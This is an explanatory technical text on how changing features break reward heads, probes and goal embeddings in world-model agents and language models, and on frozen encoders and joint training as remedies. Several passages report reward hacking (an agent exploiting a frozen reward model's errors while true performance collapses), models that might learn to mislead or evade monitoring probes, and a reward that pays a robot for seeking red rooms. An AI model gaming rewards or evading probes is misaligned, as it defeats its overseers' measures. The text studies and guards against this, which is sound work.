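An average over thousands of numbers doesn't show what changed. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, addressed this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries respond to something recognisable, such as a line break. Entry numbers don't match between separately trained dictionaries, so Du and colleagues trained a single dictionary on vectors from the original language model and 12 later versions, then froze it. Entry 500, for example, therefore stands for the same direction in every version.

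The dictionary had 12,288 entries, of which 32 were active for any one vector. Du and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and later versions by dividing the number of entries active in both by the number active in either. For example, two sets of 32 that share 27 entries have an overlap of 0.73. Over 600 steps of training on mathematics problems, the overlap fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716.

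About ten entries accounted for most of the change in strength. Those that strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and other formatting. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so a team that tested its objective only at the end of such a run would leave it unchecked through most of the drift.

Drift also increased with depth. For the entry that changed most, average activation changed by 0.013 at layer 6 and by 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. A head that reads an early layer would probably have been safer here. That doesn't hold for every kind of training, since distillation rotated the safety direction at every layer of Tsatsos's models.

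The overlap is still an indirect measure of what happens to an objective. It treats all entries alike, whatever their relation to w, and doesn't fall when an entry stays active at half its former strength. The dictionary also left 52 to 54% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, and features could move along w entirely within that part without changing the overlap.

### Information a model has but does not use

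A probe can pass every test while the rest of the network stops, or starts, using what the probe detects. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open language models with their post-trained versions (post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant). One test used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every version, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly, but the models' own answers were not always as accurate. Before post-training, the answers of a model called Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Afterwards they had a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test could register.

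Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The average d′ of the answers fell by 0.34, although probes could still tell the texts apart. Similarly, a robot's reward head may score every scene correctly while the part that chooses actions no longer responds properly to the features. Evaluators therefore need to test the robot's behaviour as well as its reward head.

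Laubrock also found that drift depended on where in the prompt a probe read the features. On the authorship task, probes reading the text itself lost an average of 0.15 or less in d′ when moved between the original and post-trained versions. Probes reading the last position, where the model forms its answer, lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes had the maximum score, so a small loss would not show. The main exception was probes on short chat messages, whose largest loss was 0.16.

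CKA results were similar for three of the models, with values of 0.97 or more on the text and medians of 0.65 to 0.85 at the last position. In the two Gemma 3 models, however, median CKA on the text was only about 0.8, yet the old probes still transferred. Laubrock warns that this form of CKA comes out too high when there are few inputs and many features, as there were here, with 238 texts and about 4,000 features.

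Two of Laubrock's results bear on the choice of anchors. A probe fitted on newspaper articles ranked AI-written and human-written chat messages in reverse order, even though the model had not been updated. In Apertus, a probe fitted only on simple statements ranked negated statements backwards before post-training (d′ of −1.43), while one fitted the same way afterwards ranked them correctly (+3.05). Refitting a head and checking it only on the kinds of inputs it was fitted on would not have revealed this change.

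### Five levels of reuse

When an old head fails, its owners need to know whether the information has moved, changed form or disappeared. Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original head to change than the last. The levels also work as diagnostic tests when applied in order.

| Level | What the test uses | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same linear head | These weights no longer fit the features; the information may be intact |
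| 2 | A new linear head on the same layer | No linear head of the kind tried can read the property there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear head on the same layer | The layer has probably lost the property, or holds it in a form the new head can't read |
| 4 | A new head on another layer | The property is unreadable at every layer tried |
| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | The material may not contain the property, or the labels may be wrong |

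Only success at level 1 means that the existing objective still works. Failure at level 1 but success at level 2 indicates that the features have moved but kept the information. This seems to have been the usual case in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, where realigning the features without new labels repaired all 111 of the stale probes that needed it.

The cup robot illustrates the difference between levels 2 and 3. Suppose the encoder now measures height from the middle of the robot's reach and reverses the sign whenever the lamp is on. A second feature is +1 in daylight and −1 in lamplight. If both kinds of light are equally common at every height, high and low cups have the same average features, and no linear head can separate them, but a head that multiplies the two features recovers the height exactly. Fel and colleagues found something similar after removing the linear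 trace of the background from one layer of an image model. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of 0.59 and a nonlinear one had an AUC of more than 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so a failure at level 3 is worth following up at another layer.

A failed refit is inconclusive, because the new head may have had too few examples or the wrong form. A successful refit can also mislead, because a flexible head may memorise its examples. The head therefore needs to be tested on fresh inputs and compared with a run on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. Laubrock's shuffled run met this standard. Success at level 5 is not evidence about the updated encoder, because the separate model has its own features.

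### An acceptance test for the cup robot

Suppose the cup robot's developers want to install an updated encoder and keep the old head. Their anchor set has 1,200 images, each from a different episode and labelled with the cup's height, which a motion tracker measured on a scale from 0 to 1. No training run has used these images. Half are ordinary scenes. Another 300 show rare situations, such as a dropped cup, a half-hidden cup or a low cup in a red room. The last 300 show cups, lamps and camera angles that are absent from the training data. Within each group, the developers vary height separately from colour and lighting, so that neither predicts height.

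They fix the limits before encoding anything, and confirm that the old encoder meets them.

| Old head on the new encoder | Ordinary (600) | Rare (300) | Unfamiliar (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in height | At most 0.03 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 |
| Pairs in correct order, for heights at least 0.1 apart | At least 98% | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Images with an error above 0.3 | None | None | None |

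For the first two rows, the developers resample the images 1,000 times to get a 95% interval, and the less favourable end of the interval has to meet the limit. The last row needs enough images to be informative. If 1% of rare scenes caused a large error, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Finding no large errors in 300 images is therefore evidence that the error rate is below roughly 1%, but a sample of that size would probably miss failures that occur once in 10,000 scenes.

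The 30-degree rotation shows why the groups need separate limits. Suppose all the ordinary images come from grey rooms, with the cup equally likely to be at any height. The new reward is 0.87 times the height, so every pair is in the correct order, but the average error is 0.07 and the update fails. If the developers notice the pattern and divide the scores by 0.87, the ordinary group passes all three checks.

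Now suppose the rare images come from rooms spread evenly between no redness and full redness. The rescaled reward is the height plus 0.58 times the redness. Only about 90% of the pairs are in the correct order, the average error is 0.29, and nearly half the images have an error above 0.3. This reward would have passed a test on ordinary images alone, even though it gives the robot an incentive to look for red rooms.

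Three more checks cover what the anchors can't:

- The robot searches for high scores, so the developers let it maximise the new reward in simulation, collect the 300 highest-scoring images and look at them. One cup resting on the table is enough to fail the update.
- They re-encode each stored goal picture and find the ten anchor images closest to it. All ten must show a cup within 0.1 of the goal's height.
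- They run 400 simulated lifts with each encoder. The update fails if the success rate drops by more than 5 percentage points. At a success rate near 90%, chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 1% of the time.

The developers reject the update if any check fails in any group, even if the average is good. Cosine similarity, CKA and concept angles don't affect this decision, but a sudden change in one of them during training is a reason to run the test early.

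After a rejection, the robot keeps its old encoder and head. The developers can fit a new linear head on 2,000 separate labelled images and, if it looks sound, submit the new encoder and head together as a new candidate. Each retry on the same anchors makes a bad candidate more likely to pass by luck, so the final candidate also has to pass on a second set of 1,200 images the developers have not used before.

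## Giving the objective a frozen encoder

The most direct way to prevent drift is to stop training the encoder that the objective uses. If the encoder's weights never change, the same image always gets the same features. Δφ(x) is then zero for every input, and a head or stored goal will keep giving the same scores.

Developers give the objective a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change, in two ways. Some build the whole agent on a single frozen encoder and train only the parts that take its features as input. Others keep training the agent's own encoder and give the objective a saved, frozen copy of an encoder.

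### One frozen encoder for the whole agent

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a world model on DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder already trained on a large collection of images. The system works like this:

1. DINOv2 divides each camera image into patches and outputs one feature vector per patch.
2. A predictor takes the features of the last few images and the robot's actions, and predicts the features ẑ of the next image. It learns from recorded movements, without any rewards, by minimising ‖ẑ − φ(x_next)‖².
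3. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences and gives each the cost ‖ẑ_T − g‖², where ẑ_T stands for the final predicted features and g for the encoded goal picture.
4. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones similar to them and repeats the process several times. This search is known as the cross-entropy method.

Freezing the encoder gives the predictor fixed targets, so training can't lower the loss in step 2 by shrinking the features. Further training can make the robot's forecasts better or worse, but it can't change which scenes match g.

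In 50 simulated trials per task, the system succeeded in 92% of trials that involved reaching with a robot arm and 90% of those that involved pushing a block to a target position. DreamerV3, which learns its own encoder from the task's images, had success rates of 64% and 30%, though Zhou and colleagues trained it without the rewards it normally uses. DreamerV3 did slightly better than the system on two easier navigation tasks. When the blocks had shapes absent from the predictor's training data, the success rate with the frozen encoder fell to 34%.

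The robot arms that Assran and colleagues tested in two laboratories use the same arrangement with a video encoder. The predictor has about 300 million weights and learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, including failed attempts. Its loss adds up the absolute errors in the predicted features, both one step ahead and after two steps in which the predictor reads its own first output. The planner minimises

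‖ẑ_T − g‖₁

where the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute differences. To move an object, the robot pursued three goal pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. Choosing each action took 16 seconds. A planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per action and never completed the cup task.

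A frozen encoder guarantees the same features for the same image, but the same scene can produce different images. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the predictor has to infer the direction of the robot's movements from the picture. Image resizing and colour correction also need to stay fixed, because changing them changes the image the encoder receives.

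The design is now common enough that *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies such models as a class and examines how far ahead their predictions remain useful for choosing actions.

### A frozen copy for the objective alone

The cup robot can keep learning if it has two encoders. Its policy (the part that chooses actions) reads the current features φ(x), while the reward comes from a frozen copy φ₀:

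r(x) = w · φ₀(x) + b

If the current features rotate by 30 degrees, the policy has to adjust, but the reward still equals the height of the cup. Every image has to pass through two encoders, which takes extra memory and computing time. An operator with several generations of stored goals may have to keep several old encoders running.

This arrangement suits agents that receive a reward after acting, because by then there is a real image to encode. A planner scores imagined outcomes, for which it has only predicted features. If those predictions are in the agent's own changing feature space, a head made for φ₀ won't work on them. The developers would need a second predictor for the frozen features, or a world model that generates whole images for the frozen encoder to process.

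Language models avoid this difficulty because their output is text, which any copy of the model can process. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a probe detects reasoning steps that a model writes only for show. The model in training writes its reasoning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text without writing an answer of its own, and the probe scores each step from the copy's internal features. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same method to reward a model for writing practice problems of suitable difficulty, and points out that the model can't raise its reward by shifting the features the probe reads. If y is the text, h₀(y) the frozen copy's features and f the probe, the reward is f(h₀(y)), so training can affect it only by changing y. The model could still raise its reward by writing text that misleads the probe.

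In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied the method to hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and flags those that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the model then writes a short passage that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the passage. During training, these reward probes read the features of the frozen original model, not those of the model being trained. All the probes learned from labels produced by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

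After 360 training steps, the trained model running with the probes was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no reward training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training on the frozen reward therefore accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

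Computing the reward for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini check every passage would have cost an estimated $344,000. Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels, so the grades and labels could contain the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Running the frozen model after deployment would have doubled the number of weights in use. Prasad and colleagues therefore tested the reward probes on the trained model's own features, and the corrections they selected were about as successful. The features had evidently moved too little to matter, as in Tsatsos's models trained only by reinforcement learning. Tsatsos warned that a model that has barely changed can't test whether a probe survives change. The hallucination experiment likewise doesn't show how much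 the frozen copy helped. (Its other purpose was to keep the student from learning to evade the probes, a separate problem that arises when a probe's score is the training target.)

### Frozen and changing encoders compared

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a direct comparison in reward shaping, which adds an extra score to the main reward to make learning easier. The main reward came from an ordinary reward model. The extra score, with a weight of 0.3, came from a small network Φ, whose inputs were the features of the prompt, the features of the response and the difference between them. Chu trained Φ in advance, froze it, and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

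If h₀ stands for the features from the frozen encoder and hₜ for those from the changing one after t steps, then

|Φ(hₜ) − Φ(h₀)| ≤ L × ‖hₜ − h₀‖

where L is the steepest rate at which Φ can change as its input moves. For a linear head, L is the length of w, so this extends the earlier limit on score changes to nonlinear heads. With a frozen encoder, hₜ equals h₀ for the same text and the limit is zero.

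Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the shaping score was 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the changing one. A fixed text's score would not vary under the frozen encoder, so the 0.002 presumably reflects changes in the responses, as may some of the 0.087. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, the win rate was 90.8% with the frozen encoder, 87.1% with the changing one, and 84.3% with the same training algorithm without shaping. Letting the encoder change eliminated more than half of the 6.5 points gained by shaping with the frozen encoder.

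This is one comparison on one model and one benchmark, and the main reward stayed the same throughout. An objective that depended entirely on the changing features could have suffered more. The frozen encoder needed no extra memory here because the training method already keeps a copy of the original model to penalise the model being trained for moving too far from it.

### Stability as one requirement among three

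Researchers looked for stable features for rewards well before these experiments. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, using only a reward for encountering something unexpected. This curiosity reward was the error in predicting the next features:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

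Here f is the prediction from the current image xₜ and the action aₜ. If φ changes, a familiar scene can become hard to predict again, and the agent is rewarded for returning to it.

Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact (few numbers and little irrelevant detail), sufficient (containing everything important) and stable. None of their four options clearly met all three requirements.

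| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network, never trained | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Network trained to compress and reconstruct images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive images | No | Yes | Possibly |

Raw pixels are perfectly stable but worked badly everywhere. The random network did surprisingly well. Agents using its features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using features trained to infer actions. The trained features beat the random ones in 55% of the games.

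Learned features had a clearer advantage over random ones when agents trained on one level of Super Mario Bros. moved to another. Both kinds helped when the new level had a similar daytime background, but only the learned features helped when it was set at night. The comparison shows that fixed random features can support learning, at least in visually simple games. It doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because the random and learned features also contained different information.

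### Distinctions the encoder never learned

Freezing an encoder preserves its omissions. If the cup robot's encoder merges height and redness when the developers freeze it, no head can separate them afterward. Assran and colleagues accept that their world model is limited by what the video encoder records.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by swapping in different frozen encoders and training a new predictor for each. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

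| Frozen encoder | Open maze | Wall with a door | Arm reaching | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DINO, one vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| R3M, trained for robotics | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, trained to classify images | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

All four encoders were equally stable, but success on the reaching task ranged from 6% to 92%. Zhou and colleagues think that compressing an image into one vector loses the spatial detail needed to handle objects. Developers could not have seen this from the maze results, so they need to test a candidate encoder on its intended task before freezing it.

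### Inputs unlike the training data

Nair and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder because its features could be arbitrary in some situations the robot reached. A frozen encoder can't be fine-tuned, so much depends on how broad its original training was.

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that agents with a world model learned no faster with pretrained encoders than with encoders trained from scratch, and performed no better in unfamiliar conditions. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that those conditions had been too mild, because the agents had already met the same types of change in training, such as different colours and positions.

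Jones and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's encoder with either DINOv2 or CLIP (an encoder trained on images and their captions). They kept the new encoder frozen, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of it. In a simulated task of picking up objects from a table, the pretrained encoders again did worse than one trained from scratch when only the objects and their positions changed. When the researchers gave the table a darker wood texture, the agent with the encoder trained from scratch and the agents with fully fine-tuned encoders did worse than random actions. The partially fine-tuned DINOv2 agent lost only 28% of its performance.

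A driving simulation gave a similar result. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its performance in mildly bad weather and 87% in heavy fog, rain and darkness. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the losses were 6% and 33%. But frozen CLIP was clearly the worst encoder in good weather, probably because its features contain little spatial detail. None of the pretrained encoders made learning significantly faster, which agrees with the earlier study.

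Under the hardest conditions, partial fine-tuning beat freezing in three of four comparisons, although each result rests on only three training runs. These agents kept retraining their reward predictors, so the study doesn't show whether an old head or goal would still have worked after the fine-tuning. A robot could perhaps get the advantages of both fine-tuning and freezing by partly fine-tuning its own encoder and using a frozen copy for the objective.

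### Distances that ignore the task

Freezing the encoder doesn't correct a goal embedding that gives too little weight to the features that matter. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated agent that has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. A linear readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from the features, but planning by distance to the goal embedding succeeded in only 1.7% of trials.

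The features that encode position accounted for only 0.5 to 0.7% of the squared distance. A plan that removed the position error would therefore lower that distance by less than 1%, and a slight change in the other features could cancel the gain. When Li and colleagues measured distance using only the position features, the success rate rose to 90.8%. A much larger search with the original distance reached only 2.5%, because that distance still ranked the plans wrongly.

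To repair the ranking without retraining the world model, Li and colleagues added a small head m that takes two feature vectors as input. They trained it on pairs of moments from recorded journeys to predict the number of steps between them, |tᵢ − tⱼ|. The planner used m(ẑ_T, g) as its cost. A point just behind the wall may look close to the goal, but in the recordings it takes many steps to get from one to the other.

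In the main test, success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. With randomly shuffled time labels it was 0%, so the benefit came from the timing information and not from the extra network. The training pairs also had to span whole journeys. In a separate test, success was 97.5% with such pairs but 36.7% with pairs of moments at most 50 steps apart. The method failed in every trial when few of the recordings went through the doorway.

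The head helped less with physical manipulation. On a task with a cube, success rose only from 6.7% to 11.0%. In block pushing, the original distance already gave 88% success on nearby goals, and learned heads did not improve this significantly. For more distant goals, a head trained on the state of the task raised success from 40.0% to 52.7%. This head ranked candidate plans much better than the original distance did, but the robot still had to predict and control contact with the block.

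The step-count label is also the same whichever moment comes first, even though lifting a cup may take 20 steps and dropping it only one. A robot trained on these labels would learn some average of the two.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) places a small trainable layer between a frozen DINOv2 encoder and the distance calculation. In a simulated maze, the resulting distances closely matched the number of steps to the target. But the layer can drift while it trains, so the developers have to freeze it too before storing any goals.

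### Fixed errors in the reward

A frozen reward makes the same mistakes throughout training. Prasad and colleagues show an example in which the model's attempted correction was wrong, but the probe scored it 0.785 out of 1. Because the probe and its input features are frozen, the same passage in the same context will always earn that score, and training can make such passages more common. Measuring progress with the same probe would hide the problem. *Drop the Act* calculates the share of reasoning written for show from its frozen probe's scores, so that figure can't show the probe's errors.

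*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a frozen reward model while the rest of the agent kept learning. The environments gave extra reward for unwanted behaviour, and the reward model had learned from earlier experience to predict the reward the agent should receive. When the model had learned the true reward, freezing it was enough to prevent the unwanted behaviour. In other cases, the agent exploited the model's mistakes. In one training run, the predicted reward rose far above anything the agent could obtain, while its true performance collapsed.

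Unfreezing the reward model would not have solved this, because the model would have kept learning from the environment's rewards, including the bonus for the unwanted behaviour.

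## Training the features and the reward head together

A reward head can also stay correct while its encoder keeps changing, as long as the head keeps learning too. Joint training adjusts the encoder, the world model and the reward head in a single run, using a reward recorded with each image. These recorded rewards, called labels, come from outside the network. In a video game they are the points scored, and for the cup robot they could be heights from a motion tracker. The head's weights w are then only an estimate of the objective, and training keeps correcting that estimate using the labels.

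Three well-known families of agents with learned world models work this way: TD-MPC, MuZero and Dreamer.

### Which losses shape the features

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the losses of TD-MPC2 in simplified form. Writing zₜ for the features of the image at step t and aₜ for the action, they are

reward loss: (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²
value loss: (Q̂(zₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)²
consistency loss: ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖²

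Here r̂ₜ is the head's predicted reward and rₜ is the label. Q̂ estimates the total future reward, and yₜ is its training target. ẑₜ₊₁ is the world model's prediction of the next features. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the true next features as a constant, so it can't reduce the error by moving them towards the prediction. All three losses still change the encoder, because both heads and the world model take zₜ as input.

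Newt, the 2026 successor to TD-MPC2, trains one model on hundreds of tasks described in words. According to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Newt, like TD-MPC2, predicts future features and rewards without reconstructing images.

The features in MuZero, an agent for board games and Atari games, are less closely tied to what the camera or screen shows. MuZero searches through predicted futures and uses the results as training targets for its choice of action and its value estimate, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. It also learns to predict rewards. None of these losses requires the features to describe the image. EfficientZero, a later version, adds a loss that compares predicted features with actual ones, much as TD-MPC2 does.

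DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), trains its features to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Two further loss terms reduce the gap between the encoder's features and the world model's prediction of them, one by moving the prediction, with weight 1, and the other by moving the features, with weight 0.1. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the features, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

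*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained in separate stages. The first stage trains an image encoder to reconstruct partly hidden video frames, then freezes it. A transformer then learns to predict the encoder's features. The reward head takes the transformer's output as input, and its gradients update the transformer, which also continues to train on the video prediction loss. The last stage freezes the transformer too and trains only the policy and value heads, using imagined experience.

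| System | What the features have to predict | How far reward gradients reach | What ties the features to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, choice of action | Encoder | Nothing direct |
| TD-MPC2, Newt | Reward, value, next features | Encoder | Predicting the next features |
| DreamerV3 | Image, reward, value, end of episode, next features | Encoder | Reconstruction |
| Dreamer 4 | Next frame's features, actions, rewards | Transformer only | A frozen encoder trained on reconstruction |

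### How far the head lags behind

A reward head trained together with the features can compensate for drift, as the next layer does in the earlier algebra. But a label can correct an error only after the error has appeared, so the head always lags behind a changing encoder.

The size of the lag is easy to work out for a single feature. Let the correct weight move by v at every training step, and let training close a fraction η of the gap e between the correct weight and the head's actual weight. Then

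eₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)eₜ + v

The gap stops growing when training removes as much as drift adds. That happens when ηe = v, so the steady gap is

e = v/η

With v = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the gap settles at 0.1. A head that starts correct reaches half this gap after about 69 steps.

The same calculation works for a rotation. Suppose the cup robot's features turn by v = 0.001 radians per step, and height and redness vary independently and equally. After 524 steps the features have turned by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example. A jointly trained head with η = 0.01 lags behind them by an angle whose tangent is v/η, or about 5.7 degrees. Its reward is 0.99 of the height plus 0.10 of the redness, while a fixed head's reward includes 0.5 of the redness.

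Raising η shortens the lag, but it also makes the head follow errors in individual labels. If those errors have standard deviation σ and the feature has unit size, they add a variance of about ησ²/2 to the head's weight. The total squared error, v²/η² + ησ²/2, is smallest when η³ = 4v²/σ². For v = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the best η is about 0.025, which gives a lag of 0.04 and random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

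Joint training can also reduce v. When drift changes the predicted reward, the reward loss counteracts the drift in the encoder as well as correcting the head. How strongly it counteracts the drift depends on its weight relative to the other losses, which may be moving the features in ways unrelated to reward.

### Slow features and a fast head

The ratio v/η is small when the features change slowly and the head adapts quickly. Researchers call this two-timescale learning. The classical convergence theorems, which go back to Vivek Borkar's work in the 1990s, require the slow step size to become negligible compared with the fast one as training proceeds. They also require the weights to stay bounded and the head to converge to a single best fit for any fixed encoder, which rules out redundant features. Many agents use constant learning rates and collect new kinds of data as they improve, so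 they don't strictly meet these conditions.

Tang and Munos analysed features and a value head that learn together in very small steps. They found no general guarantee that the combined system behaves well, but they proved that the error of the value estimates can't increase if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from any state x to any state y as often as from y to x. An environment where a cup takes twenty steps to lift and one to drop isn't reversible.

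The proof needs the matrix D(I − γP) to be symmetric, where D records how often each state occurs, P contains the transition probabilities and γ is the weight on future rewards. A reward head always meets this condition. It predicts only the immediate reward, so γ = 0 and the matrix reduces to D, which is diagonal and so symmetric in any environment. The error of a jointly trained linear reward head therefore can't increase under these very small steps, provided the reward loss alone changes the encoder. In Dreamer and TD-MPC2, other losses also change the encoder, so the head lags behind it again.

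Tang and Munos also simulated 100 random environments, most of which probably violated reversibility, and the value error still tended to fall. It fell faster when the head's learning rate was ten times the encoder's, and fastest when they refitted the head completely at every step. But the Atari results showed that a very fast head can leave the encoder with too little to learn.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), a variant of DreamerV3, uses the same idea. It removes image reconstruction and trains the world model to predict continuous features of the next image. The predictor has a higher learning rate than the encoder, to keep it close to its best fit as the features change. This replaces the averaged copy of the encoder that some similar methods use.

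### When the labels stop

Suppose the cup robot moves from a laboratory with a motion tracker to a kitchen without one, and its encoder keeps learning from video. The fraction η drops to zero while v stays the same. If the features keep turning at 0.001 radians per step, the head will reward only redness about 1,470 steps after the last label. The world model's prediction error won't show this, for the reason given in the swap example. Replaying old images with their labels would keep η above zero.

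Dreamer 4's design accounts for this problem. Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole transformer during the last stage brings small additional benefits, but requires continuing to apply the dynamics and reward losses "to preserve their functions". Freezing the transformer removes this requirement and takes less computing time.

A model that is learning new tasks may no longer receive reward labels for the old ones. An experiment in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 simulated tasks, including walking and handling objects, and adapts them to 10 new tasks at once. It tests whether the models learn the new tasks faster and whether they can still perform the old ones. The second test is the relevant one for drift, because the old reward predictions depend on features that change as the models learn the new tasks.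 A lower score on an old task would need further diagnosis, since the fault could be in the reward prediction, the world model or the policy.

### When rewarded events are rare

Labels can also be too infrequent for the head to keep up with the features. If only one training step in ten corrects the head, η falls from 0.01 to 0.001 on average. The rotating features then lead the head by 45 degrees, and the cup robot's reward settles at half the height plus half the redness. A feature that is nonzero only when something unusual happens, such as a cup reaching the top shelf, has the same problem, because steps on which it is zero don't correct its weight even if they have labels.

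An experiment by Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, may illustrate the problem. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned its image encoder and dynamics model on ten of those tasks and ten new ones, using 50 recordings per task. The recordings included rewards, but came from agents with varied behavior. The table shows results on the new tasks. Image quality is in decibels, where higher means more faithful reconstruction, and the task score runs from 0 to 1. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

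| Behaviour in the fine-tuning recordings | Image quality | Task score when planning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model is unreliable | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | 0.390 |

Fine-tuning on recordings of an inactive agent doubled the image quality, improved the predicted video and made the model more sensitive to actions, but the task score fell by 41%. An inactive agent probably earns few rewards, which would leave the reward head poorly fitted to the new features. But its recordings lack the skilled movements that a planner needs to predict, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes. Each score also comes from only three episodes per task.

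### When the planner imagines unlabelled states

A planner applies the reward head to predicted features of futures that haven't happened, so there are no labels for them. TD-MPC2 reduces this problem by training on predictions several steps ahead, but it can check those predictions only for recorded action sequences, and the planner will try others.

Hansen and Wang found that their model's errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the encoder could put the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data. In Pong, the predicted ball could jump back into play after a point. A reward head that is up to date on real images would still score the wrong maze or an impossible ball movement.

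One warning sign is easy to compute. The predicted features can be turned into an image and encoded again:

u = ‖ẑ − φ(decode(ẑ))‖

A large u suggests that the predicted features don't correspond to any scene the encoder has learned to represent. On 9,000 test sequences, u had a correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of predicted video, after adjustment for the amount of movement in the scene. Hansen and Wang also had the agent seek out situations where u was high, which produced the results in the fourth row of the table. In a jointly trained system, this exploration would supply new reward labels where the reward head has been corrected least.

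### What reward-trained features leave out

Labels keep the current objective accurate, but they don't make an encoder retain information that a later objective might depend on. A MuZero-style encoder for the cup robot could produce the same features for all scenes with the same cup height and best action, whatever the cup's colour. If the designers later wanted the robot to lift only red cups, no new head could recover the colour from these features.

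*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* tested this with a simulated aircraft engine, in which the true condition of the parts is known. The engine wears out slowly, and dirt builds up on top of the wear until the agent cleans it off. An encoder trained only through rewards captured the dirt, because the agent had to respond to it, but lost the underlying wear. An encoder trained to predict its observations captured the wear better but missed the dirt. Training the encoder on prediction, freezing it, and then training the policy worked as well on the original task as fully reward-driven training. It also recovered the wear better and produced an encoder that could be reused for other tasks.

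Reward can also be too weak a signal to build useful features. Reward gradients helped Hauri and Zenke's variant of DreamerV3, but most of the useful structure in its features came from predicting the next image's features. They tested it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that gives extra credit for rare achievements. It scored 16.2% over seven runs, similar to the 14.5% published for DreamerV3. The score fell to 12.7% when they stopped the reward head's gradients from changing the features, and to 3.2% when they kept those gradients but removed the prediction.

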